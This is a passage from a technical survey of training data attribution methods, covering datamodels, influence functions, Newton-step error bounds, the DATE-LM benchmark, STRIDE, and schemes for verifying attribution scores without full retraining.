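Reusing seeds can also help when testing average predictions. In their GPT-2 experiment, Vary and colleagues used the same 20 seeds for every subset. If a seed raises the loss by the same amount on every subset, the correlation doesn't change, so only the part of the seed's effect that differs between subsets adds noise.

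### Checking someone else's scores

All of these tests require a lot of training, so someone who needs to trust the scores may be unable to run them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a developer who pays people for their data in proportion to its attribution scores. The developer could secretly halve every score and pay half as much. The LDS would not reveal this, because halving the scores leaves their ranks unchanged.

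A contributor with some computing power could instead train models on random subsets and measure the mean squared error of the scores. Estimating this error to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ training runs, regardless of the dataset's size. But the contributor can't tell from the error alone how much better the scores could have been. For example, an error of 0.22 might be the best possible result, or honestly computed scores might have reached 0.022.

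The contributor therefore needs to know the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve, preferably without finding those scores. Karchmer and colleagues use an algorithm that Saunshi and colleagues published in 2022. It treats the output as the sum of a constant, the effects of single examples, and the effects of pairs and larger combinations. Let $B_k$ be the average square of the part that involves $k$ examples at a time. Additive scores with a constant can account for $B_0$ and $B_1$, so the lowest possible error is the sum of the remaining $B_k$.

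To estimate these quantities, one trains on a random subset and then on a partial copy of it. The copy keeps each example's status, in or out, with probability $c$, and otherwise draws it again at random. The average product of the two outputs is

$$B_0 + B_1 c + B_2 c^2 + \dots$$

Measuring the average product at $c = 0$ and at two small values of $c$ gives estimates of $B_0$ and $B_1$. At $c = 1$ the two subsets are identical, so the average product is the sum of all the terms. Subtracting $B_0$ and $B_1$ from that sum gives the lowest possible error.

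This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ training runs. The contributor can pass most of them to the developer, even without trusting the developer:

1. The contributor sends a list of random subsets, each with a seed, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models together with the attribution scores.
3. The contributor repeats the marked runs and rejects everything if any of the models don't match.
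4. The contributor uses the returned models to estimate the lowest possible error, then trains some further models to estimate the error of the submitted scores. If the two are close, the contributor accepts the scores.

The developer does on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ training runs, and the contributor does on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that is 1,000 runs for the developer and 100 for the contributor, multiplied by constants that depend on how certain the contributor wants to be. If the developer fakes many models, the spot checks will probably find one, and a few fakes don't change the estimate much.

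The guarantee is weaker for any one contributor than for the scores as a whole. When each example has a 50% chance of being in a subset, the gap between the two errors is the sum of the squared differences between the submitted scores and the best ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the developer could lower one person's score by nearly 0.1 and stay within the limit. When thousands of people share the credit, that could be the person's entire score.

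The checks also assume that repeating a training run with the same seed gives the same model. Where hardware makes this impossible, Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs or losses within some tolerance. The contributor still has to train the model many times, which rules the checks out for large language models.

### When methods answer different questions

Two attribution methods often rank the same examples differently, and researchers usually put this down to approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods may instead be answering different questions. They define influence by three choices:

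- the behavior, meaning the number to explain, such as a loss (the measurement $\varphi$ in the notation used here)
- the intervention, such as removing an example or giving it slightly more weight
- the training process that turns the intervention into a new model, such as full retraining or a single gradient step

Li and colleagues use the term "specification mismatch" for a difference between two methods in any of these choices. Approximation error is the difference between a method's estimate and the exact result under the same choices.

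To separate the two, they used a model simple enough that they could calculate exact answers. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 pictures from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing. Its loss has a single minimum, so retraining has one correct endpoint. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training examples by influence. They repeated this while changing one of the three choices at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$.

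| What changed | Comparison | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behavior | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behavior | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and adding a weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and adding a weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.957 |
| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian formula | 0.043 |

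The logit is the model's raw score for a class, and the hard margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other. When comparing behaviors, Li and colleagues used the same intervention and gradient step and calculated each change exactly, so approximation can't explain why the rankings differ. The soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other.

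The comparisons of interventions are more mixed. At the smallest added weight, the ranking almost matches the one for removal, but the influence has the opposite sign for 22% of examples, a difference that a rank correlation doesn't measure. The largest weight, 0.1, is extreme. If the training loss is an average, as it usually is, adding that weight is like adding 2,000 copies of the example.

The lowest figure, 0.043, is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. The inverse-Hessian formula estimates what would happen if the model reached a new minimum, which does differ from the effect of one gradient step. But the calculation also added a stabilizing term of 0.01 to the Hessian, a hundred times the model's regularization coefficient, so some of the disagreement may come from approximation.

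Li and colleagues then held all three choices fixed and compared approximate answers with exact ones. For a single gradient step, the first-order prediction of the change in loss ranked examples less accurately as the step grew. The same kind of prediction stayed accurate for the logit, which is linear in this model's parameters. The inverse-Hessian formula also became less accurate as the added weight grew.

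A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results when the behavior or the training process changed. But the rankings for removal and for added weight were almost unrelated, with a $\tau$ of −0.052 or 0.060 depending on the weight. This is hard to interpret because a neural network has no unique minimum from which to compute an exact answer.

The choice of behavior also mattered in practical tasks. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20% of its labels wrong and used attribution methods to find the wrong ones. They scored each method's ranking on a scale where guessing gets about 0.2 and a perfect ranking gets 1. TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training, scored 0.349 with the loss and 0.602 with the logit. For LiSSA, an inverse-Hessian method, switching from the loss to the logit lowered the score from 0.535 to 0.421.

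Another test used the language model Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on science questions, some with wrong answers and some with irrelevant explanations. Attribution based on the model's final answer was good at finding the wrong answers, while attribution based on the loss over the explanation did little better than chance. The explanation loss worked better for finding irrelevant explanations.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions. But if someone uses a method to predict the effect of removing data, it is no defence that its scores may correctly answer a different question. The LDS tests how well a method predicts changes in a measurement chosen by the tester when random subsets of the training data are removed and the model is fully retrained. A low LDS means only that the method predicts those results poorly.

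Attribution methods often disagree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models and found little correlation between methods based on gradients, on the model's internal states, on text embeddings and on shared words. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. This worked better, at least for methods of the same type, and they suggest that methods can agree about pairs while disagreeing about the whole ranking. But their test fits a separate coefficient for each test example and allows it to be negative, so a method that ranked every document in reverse would count as a perfect predictor. The comparison also involved no retraining, so it can't show which method is right.

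### Testing methods by how useful they are

Retraining hundreds of times is impractical for most work on large language models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that measures how well attribution methods do three practical jobs: choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing a fact to the documents that support it. They also tested simpler methods that don't estimate influence. No attribution method was best at everything, and the simpler methods often did as well or better.

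For pretraining, each method chose data on which a one-billion-parameter model was then briefly trained further. Starting from an early checkpoint, the model averaged 46.7% accuracy on seven tests with random data, 47.8% with data from the best attribution method, and 47.7% with data from a classifier that picks out educational text. From a later checkpoint, the classifier did best. In fine-tuning, LESS, a gradient method designed for this task, did no better than random selection on any of the three target tests.

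In the toxicity task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Attribution methods did fairly well until the harmless data included safe replies to toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. On Llama-3.1-8B, LESS's score then fell from 0.627 to 0.372, while the score for WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

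Attribution had its clearest advantage in tracing facts. Earlier tests had favored word matching, because the supporting documents used the same words as the facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the documents with false ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words was no longer enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best gradient method found 62.6% of the supporting documents among its top 50 results, compared with 31.3% for word matching. But comparing the model's internal representations of the texts found 62.5% without using gradients.

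These tasks don't measure whether a method can predict the effect of removing data. WildGuard can recognize a toxic example without any information about what the model learned from it, and an accurate attribution method would give that example a low score if it had hardly affected the model.

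## Can the response be learned from many retrained models?

Testing an attribution method usually involves training hundreds of models on random subsets of the data. With enough of these models, one can learn from their results how the output depends on the training set, without computing derivatives.

### Sharing models between examples

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) studies how much each training image affects a classifier's accuracy on each test image. Measuring this by removing one image at a time would take about $n/\sigma^2$ training runs, where $n$ is the number of training images and $\sigma$ is the desired standard error. With 50,000 images and a standard error of 0.1, that is five million runs.

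They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the images. To estimate a training image's effect on a test image, they took the fraction of models trained with the training image that classified the test image correctly, and subtracted the same fraction for models trained without it. Every model contributes to the estimate for every training image, because it was trained either with or without that image. The number of training runs needed therefore depends on the accuracy required, but not on the size of the dataset.

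They used 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets. By their error formula, estimates from 2,000 models have a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to find strong effects, such as the 1,641 pairs in ImageNet where a training image raised the accuracy on a test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. But the estimates are too imprecise for adding up many small effects. If the errors were independent, the sum of 100 estimates would have a standard error of up to about 50 percentage points.

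### Regression on subsets

Ilyas and colleagues turned this into a regression problem. They train a model on each of $m$ random subsets, all containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of the data. For subset $j$ they record the output $y_j$ and a list $u^{(j)}$, which has a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for each of the others. A linear datamodel predicts the output as $\beta_0 + \beta \cdot u$, with one coefficient per training example. They choose the coefficients by minimizing

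$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\beta_0 + \beta\cdot u^{(j)} - y_j\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\beta_i|.$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty, known as the lasso, that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It is included because most training images are expected to have little effect on the model's output for any given test image. Without the penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 training runs predicted the results of training on new subsets less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 runs with the best value of $\lambda$.

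The measurement is the hard margin, which is positive when the model is right. Recording only whether the model was right would have wasted much of the data, because for over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either every model was right or every model was wrong, which leaves no variation to explain.

They did this for CIFAR-10 and Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images labeled by land use. FMoW has 21,404 training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

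| Share of the data in each subset | Models trained, CIFAR-10 | Models trained, FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | none |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new half-size subsets of CIFAR-10, trained 100 models on each, and compared the average margins with the predictions. The correlation was above 0.99 when all the test images were pooled. Some images have much higher margins than others whatever the subset, so even predicting each image's average margin for every subset would score well. But plots for single images also showed a close linear relationship.

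A harder test compares the predictions for one test image at a time with the outputs of single training runs. On this test, datamodels fitted to 100,000 runs had an average rank correlation of 0.32. Much of the shortfall comes from chance differences between runs. In Vary and colleagues' experiments with the same type of network and dataset, these differences limited even a perfect prediction to a correlation of 0.48.

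In the same test, applying the difference-of-averages method to right and wrong answers gave a rank correlation of 0.05 using 100,000 models. Switching to margins raised it to 0.21, and fitting the datamodels' penalized regression raised it to 0.32. With half-size subsets and unlimited runs, the difference of averages and a regression without the penalty would give the same coefficients up to a constant factor, so the datamodels' advantage comes mostly from using margins and from the penalty, which reduces noise.

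### From coefficients to removals

A coefficient gives the predicted effect of including an example, so its sign has to change for a removal. On the full dataset, the datamodel predicts $\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i$. Without the deletion set $D$, it predicts the same sum minus the coefficients of the members of $D$. The predicted change is therefore

$$-\beta\cdot 1_D.$$

If three images have coefficients of 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01, removing them should change the margin by −0.05. In the first-order prediction, $-\beta_i$ takes the place of the derivative with respect to the downweight $w_i$. (Ilyas and colleagues report the output before removal minus the output after it, so their effects have the opposite sign.)

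These predictions are about removing chosen sets of images, and the data used to fit the regression contained almost no such removals. To test the predictions, Ilyas and colleagues took 300 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from FMoW, removed sets of up to 1,280 training images, and retrained 10 or 20 times per set. Each set contained the images with the highest datamodel coefficients, those with the lowest, or those ranked most relevant by one of three other methods. Predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. Some of this correlation is easy to achieve because removing more images generally has a larger effect, but the result is still much better than one could expect from a model fitted only to random halves of the data.

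They also tried to make the predictions fail. When they removed up to 10,240 images, about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the correlation between predicted and actual changes stayed high, but the actual changes scattered more widely around the predictions. Removing up to 2,560 images with coefficients of zero had a negligible effect, as predicted. The coefficients also predicted changes in a larger network, ResNet-18, though less accurately.

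Datamodels can also identify test images that the model classifies correctly only because of a few training images. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues removed increasingly large sets of the training images with the highest coefficients, retrained, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin below zero. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing about 250 training images or fewer was enough to cause misclassification. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, compared with over 600 using the best competing method. The first estimates were too low: when the researchers removed exactly the estimated number, only 67% of the test images were misclassified. Removing 20% more raised this to 92%, and the published figures include the extra 20%.

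### An average over smaller training sets

A coefficient fitted to half-size subsets describes an example's average effect when half of the other examples are missing, which can differ greatly from its effect in the full dataset. Suppose an output is 1 if training includes at least one of two identical pictures, and 0 otherwise. Removing one picture from the full dataset changes nothing. In a random half, the other copy is missing half of the time, so including a picture raises the output by 0.5 on average. The datamodel therefore gives each picture a coefficient of 0.5. For the full dataset, it wrongly predicts a change of −0.5 for removing one picture, but correctly predicts −1 for removing both.

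When a training example has ten copies, a half-size subset almost always contains at least one of them, so each copy's coefficient is close to zero. The datamodel therefore predicts almost no change from removing all ten. Using smaller subsets spreads the effect over the copies but can overstate it. The true change from removing all the copies is −1 in every case below.

| Chance of including each example | Predicted change, two copies removed | Predicted change, ten copies removed |
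|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.80 | −3.87 |
| 20% | −1.60 | −1.34 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.02 |
| 75% | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The best subset size depends on how many examples are removed, so Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at several sizes. In a simulation with a small linear regression model, they found that small subsets worked better for predicting the effect of removing large groups, while large subsets worked better for small groups.

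They also explain how these coefficients relate to derivatives. If training includes each example independently with its own probability, the expected output is a function of those probabilities. The coefficients are approximately the slopes of this function where every probability equals $\alpha$. An influence function is also a list of slopes, but each describes the effect of slightly downweighting one example when all the others are present. The two would generally differ even if $\alpha$ were close to 1, because a coefficient would then approach the effect of removing the example completely, while the influence function would still describe a slight downweighting.

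Training on a subset also removes examples differently from Gunn's downweights. It rebuilds the dataset without them, so they leave no gaps in the training order, whereas downweighted examples do.

### Why a linear function can fit random subsets

It is surprising that the result of training a neural network should be close to a sum of separate contributions. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, offer an explanation that depends very little on how neural networks work. They average the output over training runs and suppose that each subset includes every example independently with probability $p$. Define

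$$z_i = \frac{u_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Any function of the list $u$ is then exactly equal to a sum

$$F(u) = \sum_S a_S \prod_{i\in S} z_i,$$

with one term for every possible set $S$ of training examples. The empty set gives a constant, single examples give linear terms, and larger sets give interactions. The terms are uncorrelated over random subsets, so the average of $F^2$ is the sum of all the $a_S^2$. Grouping these squares by the size of $S$ gives the quantities $B_0, B_1, B_2, \dots$ that Karchmer and colleagues use to check attribution scores.

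Because the terms are uncorrelated, the best linear fit consists of the constant and the linear terms, and its average squared error is $B_2 + B_3 + \dots$. Saunshi and colleagues prove that its coefficients, $\beta_i = a_{\{i\}}/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, equal each example's average effect over random subsets. They also show that, with half-size subsets and unlimited runs, the lasso penalty moves every coefficient $2\lambda$ closer to zero and sets those smaller than $2\lambda$ in magnitude to zero. A datamodel fitted with this penalty will therefore tend to understate the total of many small effects with the same sign.

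The linear fit is good if the interactions are small. Saunshi and colleagues connect this to noise stability, which measures how similar the outputs are for two overlapping subsets. To get the second subset, keep each example's status with probability $c$ and otherwise draw it again. Let $h(c)$ be the average product of the two outputs, divided by the average squared output. Since the average product contains $B_k$ multiplied by $c^k$, every interaction loses at least a share $1-c^2$, which gives

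$$\frac{B_2 + B_3 + \dots}{B_0 + B_1 + B_2 + \dots} \le \frac{1-h(c)}{1-c^2}.$$

If $h(c)$ is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the interactions must be small. The paper's reason for expecting high stability is an intuition about learning that it doesn't prove for neural networks. Both subsets are random samples of the same data with a common core, and with enough data two such samples should produce models that behave similarly.

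The bound is also weak as an explanation because its denominator includes $B_0$, the squared average output. An output that hardly changes from subset to subset therefore counts as a good linear fit, even if all of its variation comes from interaction. With the two identical pictures and $p = 0.5$, $B_0$ is 9/16, $B_1$ is 2/16 and $B_2$ is 1/16. The fit looks good because the interaction is only a twelfth of the total, but it is a third of the variance. When $c$ is small, $h(c)$ can be close to 1 only if the constant dominates, because the linear terms contribute very little to it.

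Saunshi and colleagues estimated the share of the interactions for 1,000 test examples without fitting any datamodels. The share was below 0.1 for almost half of them. The fit was best where models were confidently right or wrong, and much worse where the average margin was close to zero. A large average margin increases $B_0$ and so automatically lowers the share, which may explain part of this pattern. The pattern still matters because removing data is most likely to change the model's answer on examples with margins near zero.

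### What this leaves open for chosen deletions

A small average error over random subsets doesn't guarantee a small error on a particular subset. Random halves of the data almost never leave out every example in a given group of 20, so a datamodel can be badly wrong about removing that group and still have a small average error. Saunshi and colleagues' upper bound on the error for removing a group grows exponentially with the group's size.

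They also show that large errors can occur. Suppose a model recognizes a test image only if its training data include more than half of a set of 100 related images, each included with a probability of 75%. One image changes the output only when exactly 50 of the other 99 are present, which has a probability of about 0.00000009. The coefficients of all 100 therefore add up to about 0.000009, yet removing all 100 from the full dataset lowers the output from 1 to 0.

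Ilyas and colleagues may have avoided such failures because they measured margins, which have no upper limit, rather than probabilities. A probability cannot rise above 1, so once a model has seen many related images, removing one barely changes it. If the probability of the correct label is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of the number of related images, then the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the combined probability of all other labels is exactly linear in that number, and the effects of removing separate images add up. Real networks may not follow such a curve.

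The evidence for using datamodels on chosen deletions therefore comes from the retraining experiments, which covered only image classifiers, one type of output and a limited set of ways to choose what to remove. The theory also analyses one value of $p$ at a time. Saunshi and colleagues point out that a function could behave very differently at $p$ = 50% and $p$ = 60%, though they doubt that trained networks do. Predictions about the full dataset require extrapolating from 50% or 75% to 100%.

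### What the training runs cost

Datamodels have two advantages over methods based on derivatives. They treat training as a black box, so they work for any procedure that one can rerun, even if some steps have no useful derivative. They also estimate the average over training runs directly, because every run can have its own seed, though this is a drawback for someone asking about one particular model.

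The main obstacle is computing time. Each model trained on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so all 300,000 took about 59 days of processor time. If each run had taken a day, the total would have been over 800 years. The same runs serve every test image, and one could in principle keep the models for later questions, but Ilyas and colleagues stored only the outputs. A developer who did the same would have to train all the models again if an artist later complained about a newly generated image.

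### Replacing the retrained models with small corrections

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) try to keep the regression while avoiding the retraining. They start from one trained language model, keep its parameters fixed, and learn a small correction for each of many subsets of the training data. Each correction, which they call a steering operator, uses the model's activations at a late layer to shift its predictions. All the subsets share one small network that compresses the activations to 32 numbers, so each subset needs only a small set of its own parameters.

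The loss for training the corrections has three terms. The first rewards better predictions on the text in the subset. The second penalizes changes to the model's predictions on other text. The third penalizes responses that can't be written as a sum of contributions from single examples. To attribute an output, Dagli and colleagues apply each correction in turn and record how much the loss on the test text falls. They then use lasso regression to give each training example a score, so that the scores in each subset add up to roughly the fall recorded for that subset.

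The response can be learned from far fewer subsets than there are examples if only a few examples matter. Suppose exactly one of eight examples has any effect. Three subsets are enough to find it, because each example can have its own pattern of membership in them, and the three responses reveal the pattern of the one that matters. More generally, if $k$ of $n$ examples matter, the number of subsets needed grows like $k\log(n/k)$. The largest experiment had 11.4 million pieces of training text and 1,000 subsets. For $k = 50$, the formula gives 617, though the exact number needed also depends on an unknown constant.

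The guarantee requires that effects add up exactly, that all but $k$ of them are zero, and that small groups of examples don't share too many subsets. The second condition looks doubtful outside pretraining. In pretraining, a typical test text had about 55 nonzero scores, but this is weak evidence that few true effects are nonzero, because the penalty favors solutions with few nonzero scores. After fine-tuning on FLAN, a collection of 100,000 instructions with answers, the typical number was 32,873. With $k$ that large, the formula gives about 37,000 subsets, which removes most of the advantage.

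A more basic concern is that the responses may not measure the effect of removing data. The training procedure that Dagli and colleagues set out uses no retrained models, although they describe the corrections as fitted to the results of retraining. A correction makes a model that has already seen all the data better at one subset, which is closer to the effect of extra training on that subset than to the effect of leaving it out. Feldman and Zhang had tried a related shortcut, retraining only the last layer of a network on top of fixed features. It failed completely at finding memorized examples and gave much worse estimates of influence, which suggests that much of what a network learns from single examples lies in its deeper layers.

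Despite this, STRIDE outperformed its competitors on language models in pretraining. On four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, its LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179. The next best method, AirRep, which learns to predict influence from text embeddings, scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models and was too slow for the largest. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on that model, compared with an estimated 116 for AirRep. All of these scores are low, so even STRIDE's predictions only weakly matched the actual ranking of the subsets by their effect on the output.

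Results elsewhere were mixed. On a fine-tuned language model, STRIDE had the highest LDS on two datasets, but AirRep beat it on two others, including FLAN. On CIFAR-10, STRIDE came third, behind two gradient-based methods. In another test, Dagli and colleagues took one training step on the highest-scoring examples and compared the gain in the test text's log-probability with the gain from a step on random examples. The difference was never larger than 0.0125 in pretraining and was usually negative. They count negative values as a success, but by their own formula a negative value means the chosen examples helped less than random ones.

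## What can be computed from the finished model alone?

Influence functions need only the finished model's parameters and the training data, which is even less than STRIDE needs. They estimate the derivatives of the response function from the slope and curvature of the loss at those parameters, without retraining a model or using a record of the training run.

### Deriving the influence function

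Suppose training always finds the parameters that minimize the weighted average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (1-w_j)\,\ell_j(\theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum. The trained parameters, written $\theta(w)$ because they depend on the weights, therefore satisfy

$$\sum_j (1-w_j)\,\nabla\ell_j(\theta(w)) = 0.$$

This holds for every choice of weights, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $w_i$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $w_i$ is zero too. Raising $w_i$ takes away part of example $i$'s gradient. It also moves the parameters, which changes all the other gradients. At $w = 0$ the two effects must cancel:

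$$-\nabla\ell_i(\theta) + nH\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial w_i} = 0.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. Solving for the derivative, and then applying the chain rule to the measurement $\varphi$, gives

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\varphi(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

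This is implicit differentiation: it finds the derivative of $\theta(w)$ without a formula for $\theta(w)$ itself.

At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Removing one example leaves a nonzero total gradient, and the parameters move until the gradients balance again. They have to move farther in directions where the loss curves less, because the gradient changes more slowly there. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$, the inverse Hessian, accounts for this by dividing the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction. The same gradient therefore moves the parameters 100 times as far where the curvature is 0.01 as where it is 1.

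### The mean of four numbers

A model with one parameter, $\theta$, is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on each number $x$ is $(\theta-x)^2/2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, which is 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so the true change in $\theta$ is −2.

The influence function predicts a smaller change. At $\theta = 4$ the gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The curvature is 1 and there are four numbers, so the predicted change is $-6/4 = -1.5$.

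An alternative is to take one step of Newton's method on the three remaining numbers. Newton's method treats a function as a parabola and moves to the parabola's lowest point. At $\theta = 4$, the remaining gradients are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, and the remaining curvatures add up to 3. The step is $-6/3 = -2$, which is exactly the true change.

Both calculations start from the same imbalance of 6. The influence function divides it by the curvature of all four examples, including the removed one, while the Newton step divides it by the curvature of the remaining three. Downweighting the 10 by $w$ gives a mean of $(16-10w)/(4-w)$. The slope is −1.5 at $w=0$ and −2.67 at $w=1$, so the tangent at $w=0$ underestimates the total fall.

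For a general deletion set $D$, with $H_j$ the Hessian of the loss on example $j$, the two estimates of the change in the parameters are

$$\Big(\sum_{j} H_j\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in D}\nabla\ell_i \quad\text{(influence function)}, \qquad \Big(\sum_{j\notin D} H_j\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in D}\nabla\ell_i \quad\text{(Newton step)}.$$

The Newton step is exact when the loss is quadratic in the parameters. But it needs a new inverse for every deletion set, while the influence function uses one inverse for all its predictions. Researchers therefore rarely use the Newton step on large models.

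### How large the errors are

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) analyses both estimates for models with a convex loss, in which every local minimum is a global one. Earlier error bounds assumed that the curvature stays above some positive level for all parameters. Logistic regression breaks this assumption, because as its parameters grow, its predictions approach 0 or 1 and the curvature falls towards zero. A penalty on large parameters restores a minimum curvature, but the penalty that gives the best predictions shrinks as the dataset grows. The earlier bounds depend on the inverse cube of that penalty, so they don't shrink even with unlimited data.

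The new theorem makes assumptions only about the area near the Newton estimate:

- Within a distance $r$ of the Newton estimate, the total loss on the remaining examples has a curvature of at least $1/C_{\text{op}}$ in every direction.
- On the straight line from the trained parameters to the Newton estimate, the Hessian changes little enough that its change multiplied by the Newton step never exceeds $C_h$ in length.
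- The product $C_h C_{\text{op}}$ is less than $r$.

The loss on the remaining examples then has a local minimum within $C_h C_{\text{op}}$ of the Newton estimate, and for a convex loss this is the retrained model. If the Hessian didn't change, the Newton step would bring the gradient to zero, so the second assumption limits the leftover gradient to $C_h$. Moving a distance $t$ away from the Newton estimate raises the outward slope by at least $t/C_{\text{op}}$. Beyond a distance of $C_h C_{\text{op}}$, the loss is therefore rising in every outward direction, so the minimum must lie within that distance.

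Rubinstein and Hopkins work out how the errors grow for logistic regression with normally distributed features. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $k$ is the number of examples removed, and both $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Distance between | Random deletion set | Worst deletion set |
|---|---|---|
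| Newton step and retrained model | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Influence function and Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

For random deletions, the second distance is about $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$ times the first. With 100 parameters and one example removed, this ratio is about 10, so almost all of the influence function's error is its distance from the Newton step. When $k$ and $d$ are similar, the rates don't show which method is better.

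Deleting $k$ of the $n$ training examples at random moves the $d$ parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the influence function's error is roughly a fraction $(k+d)/n$ of the true change. The $k/n$ term appears in the mean example, where the prediction falls short by a quarter. The $d/n$ term arises because each example supplies part of the curvature in the direction of its own gradient, and deleting the example removes that part. In logistic regression, this share of the curvature averages $d/n$. With 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, the influence function therefore gives about 90% of the Newton estimate for a typical example.

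The Newton step was also much more accurate in two experiments by Rubinstein and Hopkins, especially for larger removals. They removed random examples from a synthetic regression with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, and from a regression that classifies film reviews. For a neural network, the theorem would only show that a local minimum exists near the Newton estimate, and retraining might end in a different one.

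### What fails in deep networks

Deep networks have many minima, and training often stops before it reaches one. The Hessian may also have no inverse. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the original influence functions perform poorly in practice.

The mean example shows how having many minima can make the Hessian impossible to invert. We can replace $\theta$ with the sum of two parameters, $a + b$. Removing the 10 lowers the best sum by 2, but any split of that change between $a$ and $b$ fits equally well. The curvature is zero in the direction that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Away from a minimum the curvature can be negative, and the formula then predicts a change in the opposite direction to the push.

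Stopping early can also give a prediction the wrong sign. The two-step run from earlier, which trained on a 2 and then a 4, ended at 2.5, although the average loss is lowest at 3. The influence function predicts that removing the 2 would change the parameter by $(2.5-2)/2 = +0.25$, but the true change is −0.5. If training had reached the minimum, removing the 2 would raise the parameter. In the actual run, the parameter was still climbing from 0, and training on the 2 helped to raise it.

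Practitioners deal with the Hessian in two ways. They replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, $G$ has no negative curvature. They also add a small number $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists:

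$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\varphi(\theta)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

In the example with $a$ and $b$, this splits the change evenly between them.

Damping can also represent unfinished training. Bae, Lin and colleagues show in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* that $K$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ have about the same effect as damping of $1/(\eta K)$, because a short run makes little progress in directions of low curvature. For the two-step run, that gives $\lambda = 1$, which halves the prediction to +0.125 but leaves the sign wrong. The sign is still wrong because the formula uses the gradient at the end of the run. The run took its steps from 0 and 1, where the gradient for the 2 averages −1.5. Using that average gives a prediction of −0.375, which has the right sign but requires information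 about the run.

### The question influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original starting parameters, while the formula describes a move away from the finished model.
- Damping penalizes that move, but ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
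- If training stopped early, continuing it without the example also brings the model closer to convergence. Suppose a run on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped at 3.5. Continuing to the end without the 10 gives 2, a change of −1.5, of which −2 comes from the removal and +0.5 from finishing the training.
- The formula is linear, and the true response is a curve.
- Software for large models only approximates the product with the inverse matrix.

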